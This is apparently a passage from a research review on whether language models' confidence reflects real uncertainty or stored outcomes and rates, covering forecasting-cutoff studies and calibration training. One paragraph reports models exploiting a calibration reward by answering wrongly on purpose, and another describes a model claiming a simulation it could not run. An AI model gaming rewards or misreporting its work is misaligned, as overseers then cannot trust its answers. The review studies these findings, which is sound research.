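Models cannot answer questions about invented facts from remembered tables. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) generated fictional proteins with random properties and asked models which protein a set of measurements came from. The prompt gave the starting probabilities and all the distributions, so Bayes' rule determined the correct answer. Each protein's probability is its starting probability times the probability density of the measurements for that protein, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

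In one example, four proteins were equally likely before a measurement. The probability density of the measurement was 0.354 for the first protein, 0.012 for the third, and practically zero for the other two. The correct probability for the first protein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012) ≈ 0.967. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave that protein 0.643 when it had to answer immediately and 0.967 when it could reason first.

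The full test had 40 runs with up to six measurements each. Without reasoning, all five open models gave probabilities far from the correct ones. The three models that could reason came close to the correct probabilities when they did so, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips or answers that were cut short.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from extended reasoning in a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 15 presses, GPT-5 chose a button that had, on average, a 52% chance of being the right one given the results it had seen. With extended reasoning, this rose to 80%. The model used the evidence better, but the game doesn't measure calibration because it records choices rather than stated probabilities.

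A lookup predictor could not have produced the protein results, since neither the proteins nor their probabilities existed before the test. Gemma's failures without reasoning are weaker evidence for lookup, because it usually ranked the most likely protein first but got the probabilities wrong, as a person would if they had to answer without doing the calculation.

Success on these questions is also limited evidence of general uncertainty, because all the uncertainty is in the question. A pocket calculator can apply Bayes' rule without any measure of its own reliability. General uncertainty also requires a model to notice when its own calculation may be wrong, and a harder version of the protein task suggests that models can fail to do this. The sums in that version have no exact solution and need a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized this, but in one example where it could not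 run code, it described a simulation anyway and gave one protein a probability of 0.847, when the correct figure was 0.261. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and got 0.266.

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models gave consistent probabilities for real future events. For example, a film's chance of scoring at least 95% with critics should be no higher than its chance of scoring at least 90%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the three models tested mostly broke such rules in more than half of the cases. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, Gemini broke the rules in three of 30 cases and Gemma in one. The models could keep their probabilities consistent when the conversation included their earlier answers, but not across separate conversations, as a person with settled credences would.

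## Forecasts of events before and after the training cutoff

A model's training data can contain the result of an election held before the training cutoff, but not of one held afterwards. This makes the cutoff a natural experiment. If the questions on either side of it are otherwise alike, a sudden change in the quality of a model's forecasts at that date probably comes from memorized outcomes.

A lookup predictor has no stored outcomes for events after the training cutoff, but it can still use stored rates, such as how often incumbents win. Comparing forecasts of events before and after the cutoff is therefore a good test of whether a model relies on stored outcomes, but a weaker test of whether it relies on stored rates.

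### How later information gets in

A model's training data may include information from after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) points out that developers publish cutoff dates to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has no later information. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o, and the model normally responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the prompt said that its cutoff was November 2023, the model gave the correct date of the meeting. The answer may have been a guess, because press reports in October had discussed a possible visit. The paper recommends leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

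Systems that search the web have another problem, because search engines don't reliably restrict results by date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned articles about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the 2021 attack on the Capitol.

Sometimes the choice of test questions reveals their answers. Suppose a model is tested in 2025 on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if it was no. Paleka and colleagues found this problem in at least 3.8% of the questions in one published test set and at least 10% in another. Questions written from news reports have a related flaw, since the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought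 to ask beforehand.

A model could also be calibrated by imitating human forecasters. Many test questions come from websites where forecasters had published probabilities for months or years, and a model that repeats those probabilities will be about as well calibrated as the forecasters were.

The outcomes of forecasting questions can depend on one another. Many questions about US policy in 2025 depended on who won the 2024 election, so a model that assumed the right winner would do well on all of them. A thousand questions of this kind provide much less evidence about calibration than a thousand unrelated ones.

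### A jump on Metaculus questions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 of the questions resolved before the earliest of the models' cutoffs and about 275 after the latest. (The paper gives the total as 477 in one place and 470 in another.) For comparison, they scored the forecasts that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The average Brier scores were:

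| Forecaster | Before the cutoffs | After the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| People | 0.232 | 0.243 |

People did about equally well on both sets, so the later questions were probably not much harder to predict. The models did far better than people on the earlier questions but no better on the later ones. Their scores are what we would expect if they knew about 54% of the earlier outcomes for certain and forecast the rest as poorly as the later ones, since 0.46 × 0.24 ≈ 0.11.

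A second comparison tests two models on the same questions. GPT-5.1's training cutoff is September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's is January 2025, so only DeepSeek could have stored the outcomes of questions that resolved in late 2024. On those questions, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Question difficulty can't explain this reversal, so it is the paper's best evidence for stored outcomes.

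Some details of the comparison are inconsistent or missing. The paper elsewhere gives DeepSeek's cutoff as December 2024. The late-2024 questions fall between its two main sets, and it gives no sample size for the comparison. One of its examples of an unseen event is a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon by 1 January 2025, but the Gemini model making the forecast has a stated cutoff of January 2025. That model gave the ceasefire a probability of only 45%, although it did happen, so a cutoff after an event evidently doesn't guarantee that a model has stored it.

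We also can't tell from the jump whether the models stayed calibrated. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0.24, about the same as a badly overconfident forecaster who is 90% sure and right 71% of the time.

### Asking a model to forget

If a prompt could make a model ignore what it learned after a certain date, researchers could test forecasting on any past event. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested this by telling models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, when none of the questions had resolved. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between earlier and later questions. The remaining gap was 0.111 for politics and 0.010 for business, perhaps because politics gets more coverage and so is better represented in the training data.

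Asking the models to reason before answering made little further difference. Over 98% of the written reasoning did not mention anything after January 2023, but the forecasts were better than those for events after the models' training cutoff. The gap was larger for models trained by reinforcement learning to reason (0.097) than for the others (0.067). Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that this training teaches models to justify answers they have already memorized. Another possible explanation is that the reasoning models had memorized more outcomes.

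A model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it used memorized information. That weakens the check in the LifeEval study, where Claude Sonnet 4 searched the models' responses for signs of the published life tables.

### No jump on Polymarket questions

Li, Li and Cong found no such jump on their 3,000 Polymarket questions. Half of these had resolved by the end of 2024 and half from 30 June 2025 onwards. The models saw only the text of the question. Their Brier scores were:

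| Model | Resolved by end of 2024 | Resolved from mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 |

All six models did slightly better on the later questions. The Qwen models serve as a rough control because their training cutoff is October 2023 and, according to the paper, both sets of questions came after it. A few early markets may be exceptions, since the records go back to 2021. The Qwen models' scores improved by 0.021 and 0.030, compared with 0.010 to 0.031 for the Claude models. The later questions therefore seem to have been a little easier for all the models, and the Claude models' later training data gave them no visible advantage on the earlier ones.

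Comparing Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 4.5 provides a further check, which the paper doesn't highlight. Sonnet 4.6's training cutoff is January 2026, and about 480 of the roughly 1,150 "post-cutoff" questions resolved before then. Sonnet 4.5 could not have memorized those outcomes because its cutoff is July 2025. If Sonnet 4.6 had memorized many of them, it should have clearly outperformed Sonnet 4.5 on the post-cutoff questions, but its Brier score was 0.004 worse, a difference within the margin of error.

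The paper also splits Opus's score into its parts. From the earlier questions to the later ones, reliability fell from 0.023 to 0.012 (lower is better) and resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034 (higher is better). Opus separated likely from unlikely events less well on the later questions but was no worse calibrated. This pattern would be expected if Opus's probabilities reflected general uncertainty, but the margins of error overlap, and a predictor that relied on stored rates could also produce it.

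### Prominence, base rates or the choice of questions?

The two studies' results might be compatible if models store the outcomes of famous events and few others. Li, Li and Cong tested this by sorting the markets by the amount of money traded. For the Claude models, heavily traded questions were slightly easier than lightly traded ones before the cutoff and slightly harder after it. This shift was between 0.019 and 0.045, smaller than the 0.13 jump on Metaculus. Even on the most heavily traded early questions, no Claude model scored better than 0.190.

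It is also doubtful that memory caused the shift. The larger Qwen model should not have memorized the outcomes from either period, yet its shift was 0.032, larger than that of three of the four Claude models. Perhaps the heavily traded markets of 2025 were about less predictable events.

Differences in base rates can't explain the Metaculus jump either. A forecaster who gives every question the overall share of "yes" outcomes, b, has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). To score 0.24 on the later questions and 0.11 on the earlier ones this way, the shares would have to be 40% and 13%. But then people's score of 0.232 on the earlier questions would be about twice as bad as the 0.11 from giving every question the same forecast. The base rate is also the same for DeepSeek and GPT-5.1, because both answered the same questions.

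On Polymarket, this base-rate forecaster's score fell from about 0.233 to 0.215. That drop could hide a small loss of accuracy, but not one of 0.13. Opus's lead over the base-rate forecaster barely changed, going from 0.026 to 0.022.

The choice of questions is the most plausible explanation. Only 98 of the 1,502 later Polymarket questions were about politics or geopolitics. Half were categorized as "other", and most of the rest concerned sports, cryptocurrency prices and the weather. Far more people write about a ceasefire than about the temperature in one city on one day, so a model has far more chances to memorize the outcome of the ceasefire. This explanation also fits the Metaculus study, where the gap that remained after models were told to forget was largest in politics. Alternatively, the bare text of a market question may often lack the year or another detail that a model needs to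 recall the answer. Running the same models on both sets of questions would help decide between these explanations.

### Forecasting scientific advances

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration before and after the training cutoff for three models, while neither of the studies above does so for more than one. Its test set, CUSP, contains questions based on 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. The questions cover whether an advance would happen, by what method and when.

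The multiple-choice questions ask which of four approaches would solve a problem. The figures below are for performance without web search on a random subset of 500 results. Average confidence is the reported accuracy plus the reported gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Before cutoff | 85% | 85% | 0.040 |
| | After cutoff | 82% | 82% | 0.041 |
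| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Before cutoff | 77% | 72% | 0.074 |
| | After cutoff | 72% | 71% | 0.040 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Before cutoff | 67% | 92% | 0.252 |
| | After cutoff | 57% | 90% | 0.332 |

DeepSeek-R1 behaved much like a lookup predictor. After the cutoff, its accuracy fell by ten percentage points but its confidence fell by only about one. Sonnet's confidence also barely changed, but its calibration improved because it had been underconfident before the cutoff and its accuracy fell to about the level of its confidence. Its ECE of 0.040 therefore doesn't show that it recognized the limits of its knowledge. Only GPT-5.4's confidence fell along with its accuracy, but the drop of three or four points is too small to mean much because only 123 of the 500 results came after its cutoff.

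On the yes-or-no questions the models were close to chance, with accuracy between 45% and 53% after the cutoff, and all of them were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.16 to 0.31. Wu, Lu and colleagues add that the models did worse than always answering no, which would be right 57% of the time. That comparison is unfair to the models because their accuracy figures give equal weight to the questions whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no, and always answering no scores 50% by that measure.

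The models also predicted that advances would come later than they did, by a median of four months to more than two years. Relying on an outdated stored rate of progress would have this effect, but so would the way the questions were chosen, because CUSP includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026. Suppose 100 advances are each equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years. The best single guess for each is five years from now. If the test includes only the ten or so that arrive in the first year, that guess is too late for all of them.

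### Real events with the names changed

Researchers can also make a past event hard to recognize. For *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) took five real events, including US tariff increases and the US dispute over banning TikTok. They replaced all the names and moved all the dates in each story by the same number of days, up to 180. They then revised each story until none of three language models could identify the event. The models under test read each story up to a certain date and gave probabilities for what would happen next.

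Restoring the real names and dates improved the average score by only 1.0 point out of 100. Memorized outcomes therefore seem to have contributed little, unless the models recognized events that the three checkers had missed. Removing details that could trigger a memory may work better than telling a model to ignore the memory, but the two methods have been tested on different questions.

Six models scored between 62.5 and 75.3, where always answering 50% scores 50. A simple rule based on the rate of similar events earlier in the same story scored 53.8, so the models used more information from the stories than that rate.

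The paper calls this a calibration score, but it measures something else. It subtracts the average distance between probability and outcome from a perfect score, which rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, answering 70% gives an expected distance of

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

An answer of 100% scores 0.30, which counts as better. GPT-5.5 had the highest score, and the paper reports that the models rank in the same order under the Brier score, which doesn't have this flaw. The results are good evidence that the models can forecast an unfamiliar story, but little evidence about whether their probabilities are calibrated.

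### Bots against professional forecasters

Asking about events that haven't happened yet is the safest way to keep outcomes out of the training data. Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which bots built on language models answer such questions, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers some of them too. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the average score of the ten best bots, as a team, relative to the professionals, with zero meaning a tie.

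| Tournament | Bots relative to professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result is a statistical tie, with a p-value of 0.935. That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the data are consistent with a modest lead for either side but rule out a gap like the one in 2025. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

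The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) concludes that the best AI systems can probably now forecast as well as people with exceptional forecasting records. But some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a system can match the crowd on those questions by looking up the market price, without any forecasting ability.

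These systems have an advantage over the bare models in the Polymarket study because they can search for news and combine many forecasts. CUSP gives some idea of how much search helps. On multiple-choice questions about advances after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 was right 82% of the time without search and 77% with search limited to material from before the cutoff. With unrestricted search it was right 92% of the time, presumably because it could often find the published result. Search seems to help mainly by supplying newer information, which is legitimate to use on a live question because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

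The benefit of combining forecasts follows from the Brier score. If several forecasts pᵢ have the average p̄, and the outcome is o, then

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

Suppose two bots assign probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13. Their average forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 comes entirely from their disagreement, so combining bots that make the same mistakes helps little. Combining the Claude models in the Polymarket study would also help little, because the correlation between their squared errors rose from 0.53 on the earlier questions to 0.75 on the later ones.

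Bot makers consider combining forecasts good practice, according to a survey by Metaculus after its tournament in the second quarter of 2025. But adding weak forecasters can reduce accuracy more than their differing views improve it. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the team of ten.

Language models can improve a more accurate forecast when combined with it. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) asked four open models for probabilities on 4,974 questions, without search and with a buffer of at least 31 days after each model's training cutoff. They compared these probabilities with outside forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the outside forecasts' score, but a combination of the models and the outside forecasts was 3.35% better than the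 outside forecasts alone.

To see how this is possible, let g be the market's probability, f the model's and y the outcome. If one moves the market's forecast some fraction of the way towards the model's, the largest possible improvement in the Brier score is

(E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²]

The numerator is zero if the model's disagreements with the market are unrelated to the market's errors. It grows if the model's forecasts tend to be lower than the market's where the market is too high, and higher where it is too low. The improvement is therefore evidence that the models had some information the outside forecasts lacked and were not only copying the crowd. When the researchers showed the models the outside forecast first, the possible improvement fell by about half.

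### Why beating the base rate matters

A forecaster can be well calibrated on unseen events without any insight into them by giving every event the base rate. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecast that gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A forecast that gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others is slightly worse calibrated, but it is more useful and has a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). A lookup predictor with one stored rate could produce the first forecast but not the second.

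A Brier score means little unless it is compared with the score from forecasting the base rate on the same questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. On Polymarket, the base-rate forecaster scored 0.216 on the later questions, and the four Claude models beat it by 0.024 to 0.033. Qwen2.5 32B was not significantly better than the base rate, and Qwen2.5 7B was significantly worse.

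The Claude models' lead shows that they used something about the individual questions, but it needn't have been much. Imagine that half the markets are of a kind that resolves "yes" 15% of the time, and the other half of a kind that does so 48% of the time. A table with just those two rates would have a Brier score of

0.5 × (0.15 × 0.85) + 0.5 × (0.48 × 0.52) ≈ 0.189

Forecasting the overall base rate of 31.5% for every question would score 0.216. Two stored rates would thus be enough to match the Claude models and give perfect calibration. The strong correlation between the Claude models' errors on later questions would fit this explanation, because models that rely on the same rates make the same mistakes.

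Stored rates are a much less plausible explanation for how a system could match professional forecasters. According to Metaculus, a typical question in the spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. A forecaster might start with how often companies file by a rumoured date, but would then have to weigh the latest reports about OpenAI. The professionals also know the base rates, so a system that relied on base rates alone should lose to them, as the bots did until 2025.

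The bots' tie with the professionals is the strongest result in this area against the idea that the probabilities are only stored frequencies. But it applies to ten bots working together with search tools, not to the token probabilities or stated confidence of a single model. The tournament score also combines calibration with resolution, so the tie doesn't mean the bots were as well calibrated as the professionals.

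For a single model, a stricter comparison would replace the overall base rate with separate rates for many narrow kinds of question, calculated only from events before the cutoff. Some of those rates will have changed since. If the model forecast more accurately than these rates would, and stayed calibrated on questions whose rates had changed, its confidence would have to depend on more than the frequencies in its training data.

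## Calibration in new domains, before and after confidence training

A model that is calibrated on familiar subjects can be poorly calibrated on a new one. In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers, mostly of images, on increasingly distorted inputs and found that good calibration on ordinary inputs did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. Shrey Desai and Greg Durrett reported in 2020 that the language models BERT and RoBERTa were better calibrated on text from new sources than simpler models without pretraining. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to estimate, before answering, whether it would know the answer. After training on trivia, its estimates were partly informative on other tasks but poorly calibrated.

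Since then, developers have begun using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length, and users now mostly see the confidence that a model states in writing. Researchers have also begun to reward models directly for calibrated confidence, so they can train calibration in one subject and test it in another.

### Stated confidence without special training

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked four reasoning models to answer questions from five benchmarks and state their confidence. The models were fairly well calibrated on the two older benchmarks, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, where they were usually right. Their calibration was much worse on harder benchmarks such as GPQA (graduate-level science) and SimpleQA, where they often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers.

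Across the benchmarks, a model's calibration error rose as its accuracy fell. The correlation was −1 for a Gemini model and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A correlation of −1 doesn't by itself show that a model's confidence was fixed. A model that always stated 95% would have this correlation, because its error would be 95% minus its accuracy, but so would a model whose confidence fell half as much as its accuracy.

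Mei and colleagues also varied how long two of the models reasoned. More reasoning improved accuracy and calibration on average, but on SimpleQA it raised accuracy only slightly and worsened calibration. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning raised confidence by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

Even a perfectly calibrated model could show this rise in confidence on wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 60% confidence and gets 60 right. It then thinks longer, corrects 20 of its 40 mistakes, and is certain of the corrected answers. Of the 80 answers it keeps, 60 are right, so its confidence in them should now be 75%. On the 20 questions it got wrong both times, its confidence has risen from 60% to 75%, though it was calibrated throughout. The SimpleQA result is better evidence of a problem because it includes all the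 questions.

A newer test avoids leaked questions by keeping them private. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, gave 15 models 200 handwritten multiple-choice questions on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute for each. The last column below is the Brier score each would have had by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy:

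| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

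The best models and the volunteer effectively tied on Brier score. The volunteer's score improved the most over what constant confidence would have achieved, but one person is a weak baseline for human calibration. The paper reports that five models did worse than random guessing at 25% confidence, which would score 0.1875. That comparison is harsh because most random guesses are wrong, which makes their outcomes easier to predict. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, but its confidence was still more informative than a constant.

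The unanswerable questions included the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Models tended to give 25% confidence and were right more often than that, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. This is weak evidence of general uncertainty, because the prompt defined 25 as a random guess, and a lookup predictor could also give 25% whenever it found no matching entry. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident on these questions but severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions, so recognizing an unanswerable question seems to be a different skill from noticing one's own mistakes.

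### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Damani et al. introduced a training method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers how uncertain it is, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer and sets o to 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = o − (q − o)²

The model produces several responses to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A right answer at 90% confidence receives a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at the same confidence receives −0.81. At 20% confidence, the wrong answer would have received −0.04.

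To see which confidence is best, let p be the chance that the answer is right. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's stated confidence does not affect p(1 − p). The other term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. If p is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 at 70% confidence, 0.25 at 90% and 0.30 at 100%.

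With q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model also has a reason to give the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for a right answer, the model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove that a model can get more reward by answering wrongly on purpose if the calibration penalty has more than its original weight in the reward. With double the weight, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. They found that models exploit such rewards on some questions. A model trained this way could have excellent calibration and resolution partly because it had made its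 own errors predictable.

Even the original reward gives little reason to attempt hard questions, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.1² = 0.01. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel et al., 2025) trained a forecasting model with an equivalent reward, and the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. Adding another point for a right answer raised that expected reward to 0.11, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

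### From one subject to others

Damani et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model had to detect missing information. They then tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. AUROC measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, and 0.50 is chance.

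| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR ranked its answers by confidence about as well on the other datasets as on HotpotQA, but its confidence levels were much less accurate. A model that had learned only a single success rate would have had an AUROC of 0.50. Training on mathematics instead transferred less well. ECE on five other datasets fell from 0.45 to 0.25, but AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.60.

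Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from prompting the model to discuss its uncertainty. The prompt lowered the ECE of the model trained for accuracy alone only from 0.46 to 0.39 on the other datasets, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 even without discussing its uncertainty.

Damani et al. also checked whether the RLCR model's confidence in competing answers was consistent. If only one answer can be right, the model's confidence in them should total at most 1. The totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA but often higher on other subjects, though still closer to 1 than after ordinary training. The model could therefore be highly confident in each of two contradictory answers, which makes it hard to interpret its confidence as a credence.

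*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates how often it would solve the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of its attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates whether that answer is right. The training used only mathematics problems with numerical answers.

The study's comparison methods include a simplified version of CoCA, which asks for confidence only before the answer. With a 30-billion-parameter model, CoCA had an ECE of just 0.023 on mathematics, but its AUROC was 0.508, barely above chance. Its errors elsewhere are almost exactly those of a model that states 80.5% confidence every time:

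| Test | CoCA: accuracy | CoCA: ECE | ECE if confidence were always 80.5% | CALIBER: accuracy | CALIBER: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (training subject) | 82.8% | 0.023 | 0.023 | 81.7% | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 0.190 | 0.191 | 58.0% | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 62.1% | 0.183 | 0.184 | 57.0% | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 0.756 | 0.756 | 4.9% | 0.399 |

CoCA therefore behaved like a lookup predictor with a single stored success rate, which its calibration in the training subject did not reveal. CALIBER was equally well calibrated in mathematics, but its confidence adjusted to the new subjects. Its average confidence was at least 79% in mathematics and at most 45% on SimpleQA (accuracy of 0.049 plus calibration error of 0.399). This drop was large, but smaller than the 77-point fall in accuracy.

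CALIBER's confidence training lowered the same model's ECE from 0.248 to 0.025 on GPQA and from 0.298 to 0.111 on TriviaQA. The best competing method was well behind on GPQA, at 0.090, but close on TriviaQA, at 0.119. On SimpleQA, CALIBER's training also lowered the ECE from its initial 0.887, but one competing method did slightly better, with 0.374.

CALIBER was better calibrated on GPQA than on TriviaQA, but its accuracy was nearly the same on both, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference. GPQA may be closer to the mathematics CALIBER trained on. But GPQA is also multiple-choice and has only 198 questions, so the subject may not be the reason.

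Another experiment swapped the two training targets. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the swap barely changed ECE in mathematics, the training subject (0.024 with the swap and 0.028 without), but raised it from 0.296 to 0.529 on SimpleQA. Good calibration in the training subject was again a poor predictor of calibration elsewhere.

### Training on forecasts

Chandak and colleagues tested transfer to more distant domains. To build their forecasting model, OpenForecaster, they trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on about 50,000 questions generated from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They report that this training also improved the model's calibration on SimpleQA, GPQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), none of which involves forecasting.

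Forecasting is hard, so the training may have improved calibration just by making the model less confident about everything. Lower confidence can reduce ECE without improving the model's judgement of individual questions, so better calibration is weaker evidence of general uncertainty than better ranking.

Confidence training on mathematics with CALIBER raised the 30-billion-parameter model's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.597 to 0.857, meaning its confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The model can't have learned success rates for trivia questions from training on mathematics. More likely, it already had some signal of whether it knew an answer and learned to report that signal during training.

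This makes it unlikely that the signal comes from stored success rates for particular training questions, but it doesn't show what the signal responds to. The signal could be responding only to whether a name is familiar, like the components that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma models.

### Why low confidence is hard to learn

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics using RLCR. The trained model was overconfident by 52.4 percentage points on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions from web searches. It answered 23% correctly, so its average confidence was about 76%.

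They trace much of the problem to the model's habits before training. Like the two other models they examined, it stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that a model actually produces. For a given confidence value i, the push that training gives is

(how often the model states i) × (expected reward for i − average reward)

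Suppose that stating 30% confidence would get 0.3 more reward than average. If the model states 30% in 20% of its responses, the average push toward that confidence level is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If it states 30% in only 1% of responses, the push is 0.003. A model that rarely states low confidence may therefore keep stating high confidence even when its reasoning contains signs that the answer is wrong.

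Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of training on example responses before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each mathematics problem 50 times. Each attempt's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on that problem and the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one. The training examples include every target value equally often, so the model learns to use the whole scale.

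With this extra stage, the RLCR model's ECE fell from 0.524 to 0.309 on NQ-Open and from 0.291 to 0.078 on a set of reasoning puzzles. Across eight datasets outside mathematics, average ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182, while AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71. The model's confidence was therefore much closer to its actual accuracy, but hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This means that part of the original failure came from the narrow range of confidence values the model had learned to output, not from a lack of information about its errors.

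Difficulty explains some of the rest. Even within mathematics, the original RLCR model was overconfident by 23 points on MinervaMath, a set of university-level problems. Comparing tests with similar accuracy gives a rough idea of how much the new subject itself mattered:

| Test | Subject | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Mathematics | 47.8% | 0.232 |
| MuSiQue | Facts to combine | 47.8% | 0.154 |
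| MinervaMath | Mathematics | 51.8% | 0.231 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 55.2% | 0.233 |

On tests where the model was about 50% accurate, its calibration was no worse in new subjects than in mathematics. This counts against the idea that the model was calibrated only on the subject it was trained on. No mathematics test was as hard as NQ-Open, so we can't tell whether the 52-point gap there was also due to difficulty.

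### A comparison matched for difficulty

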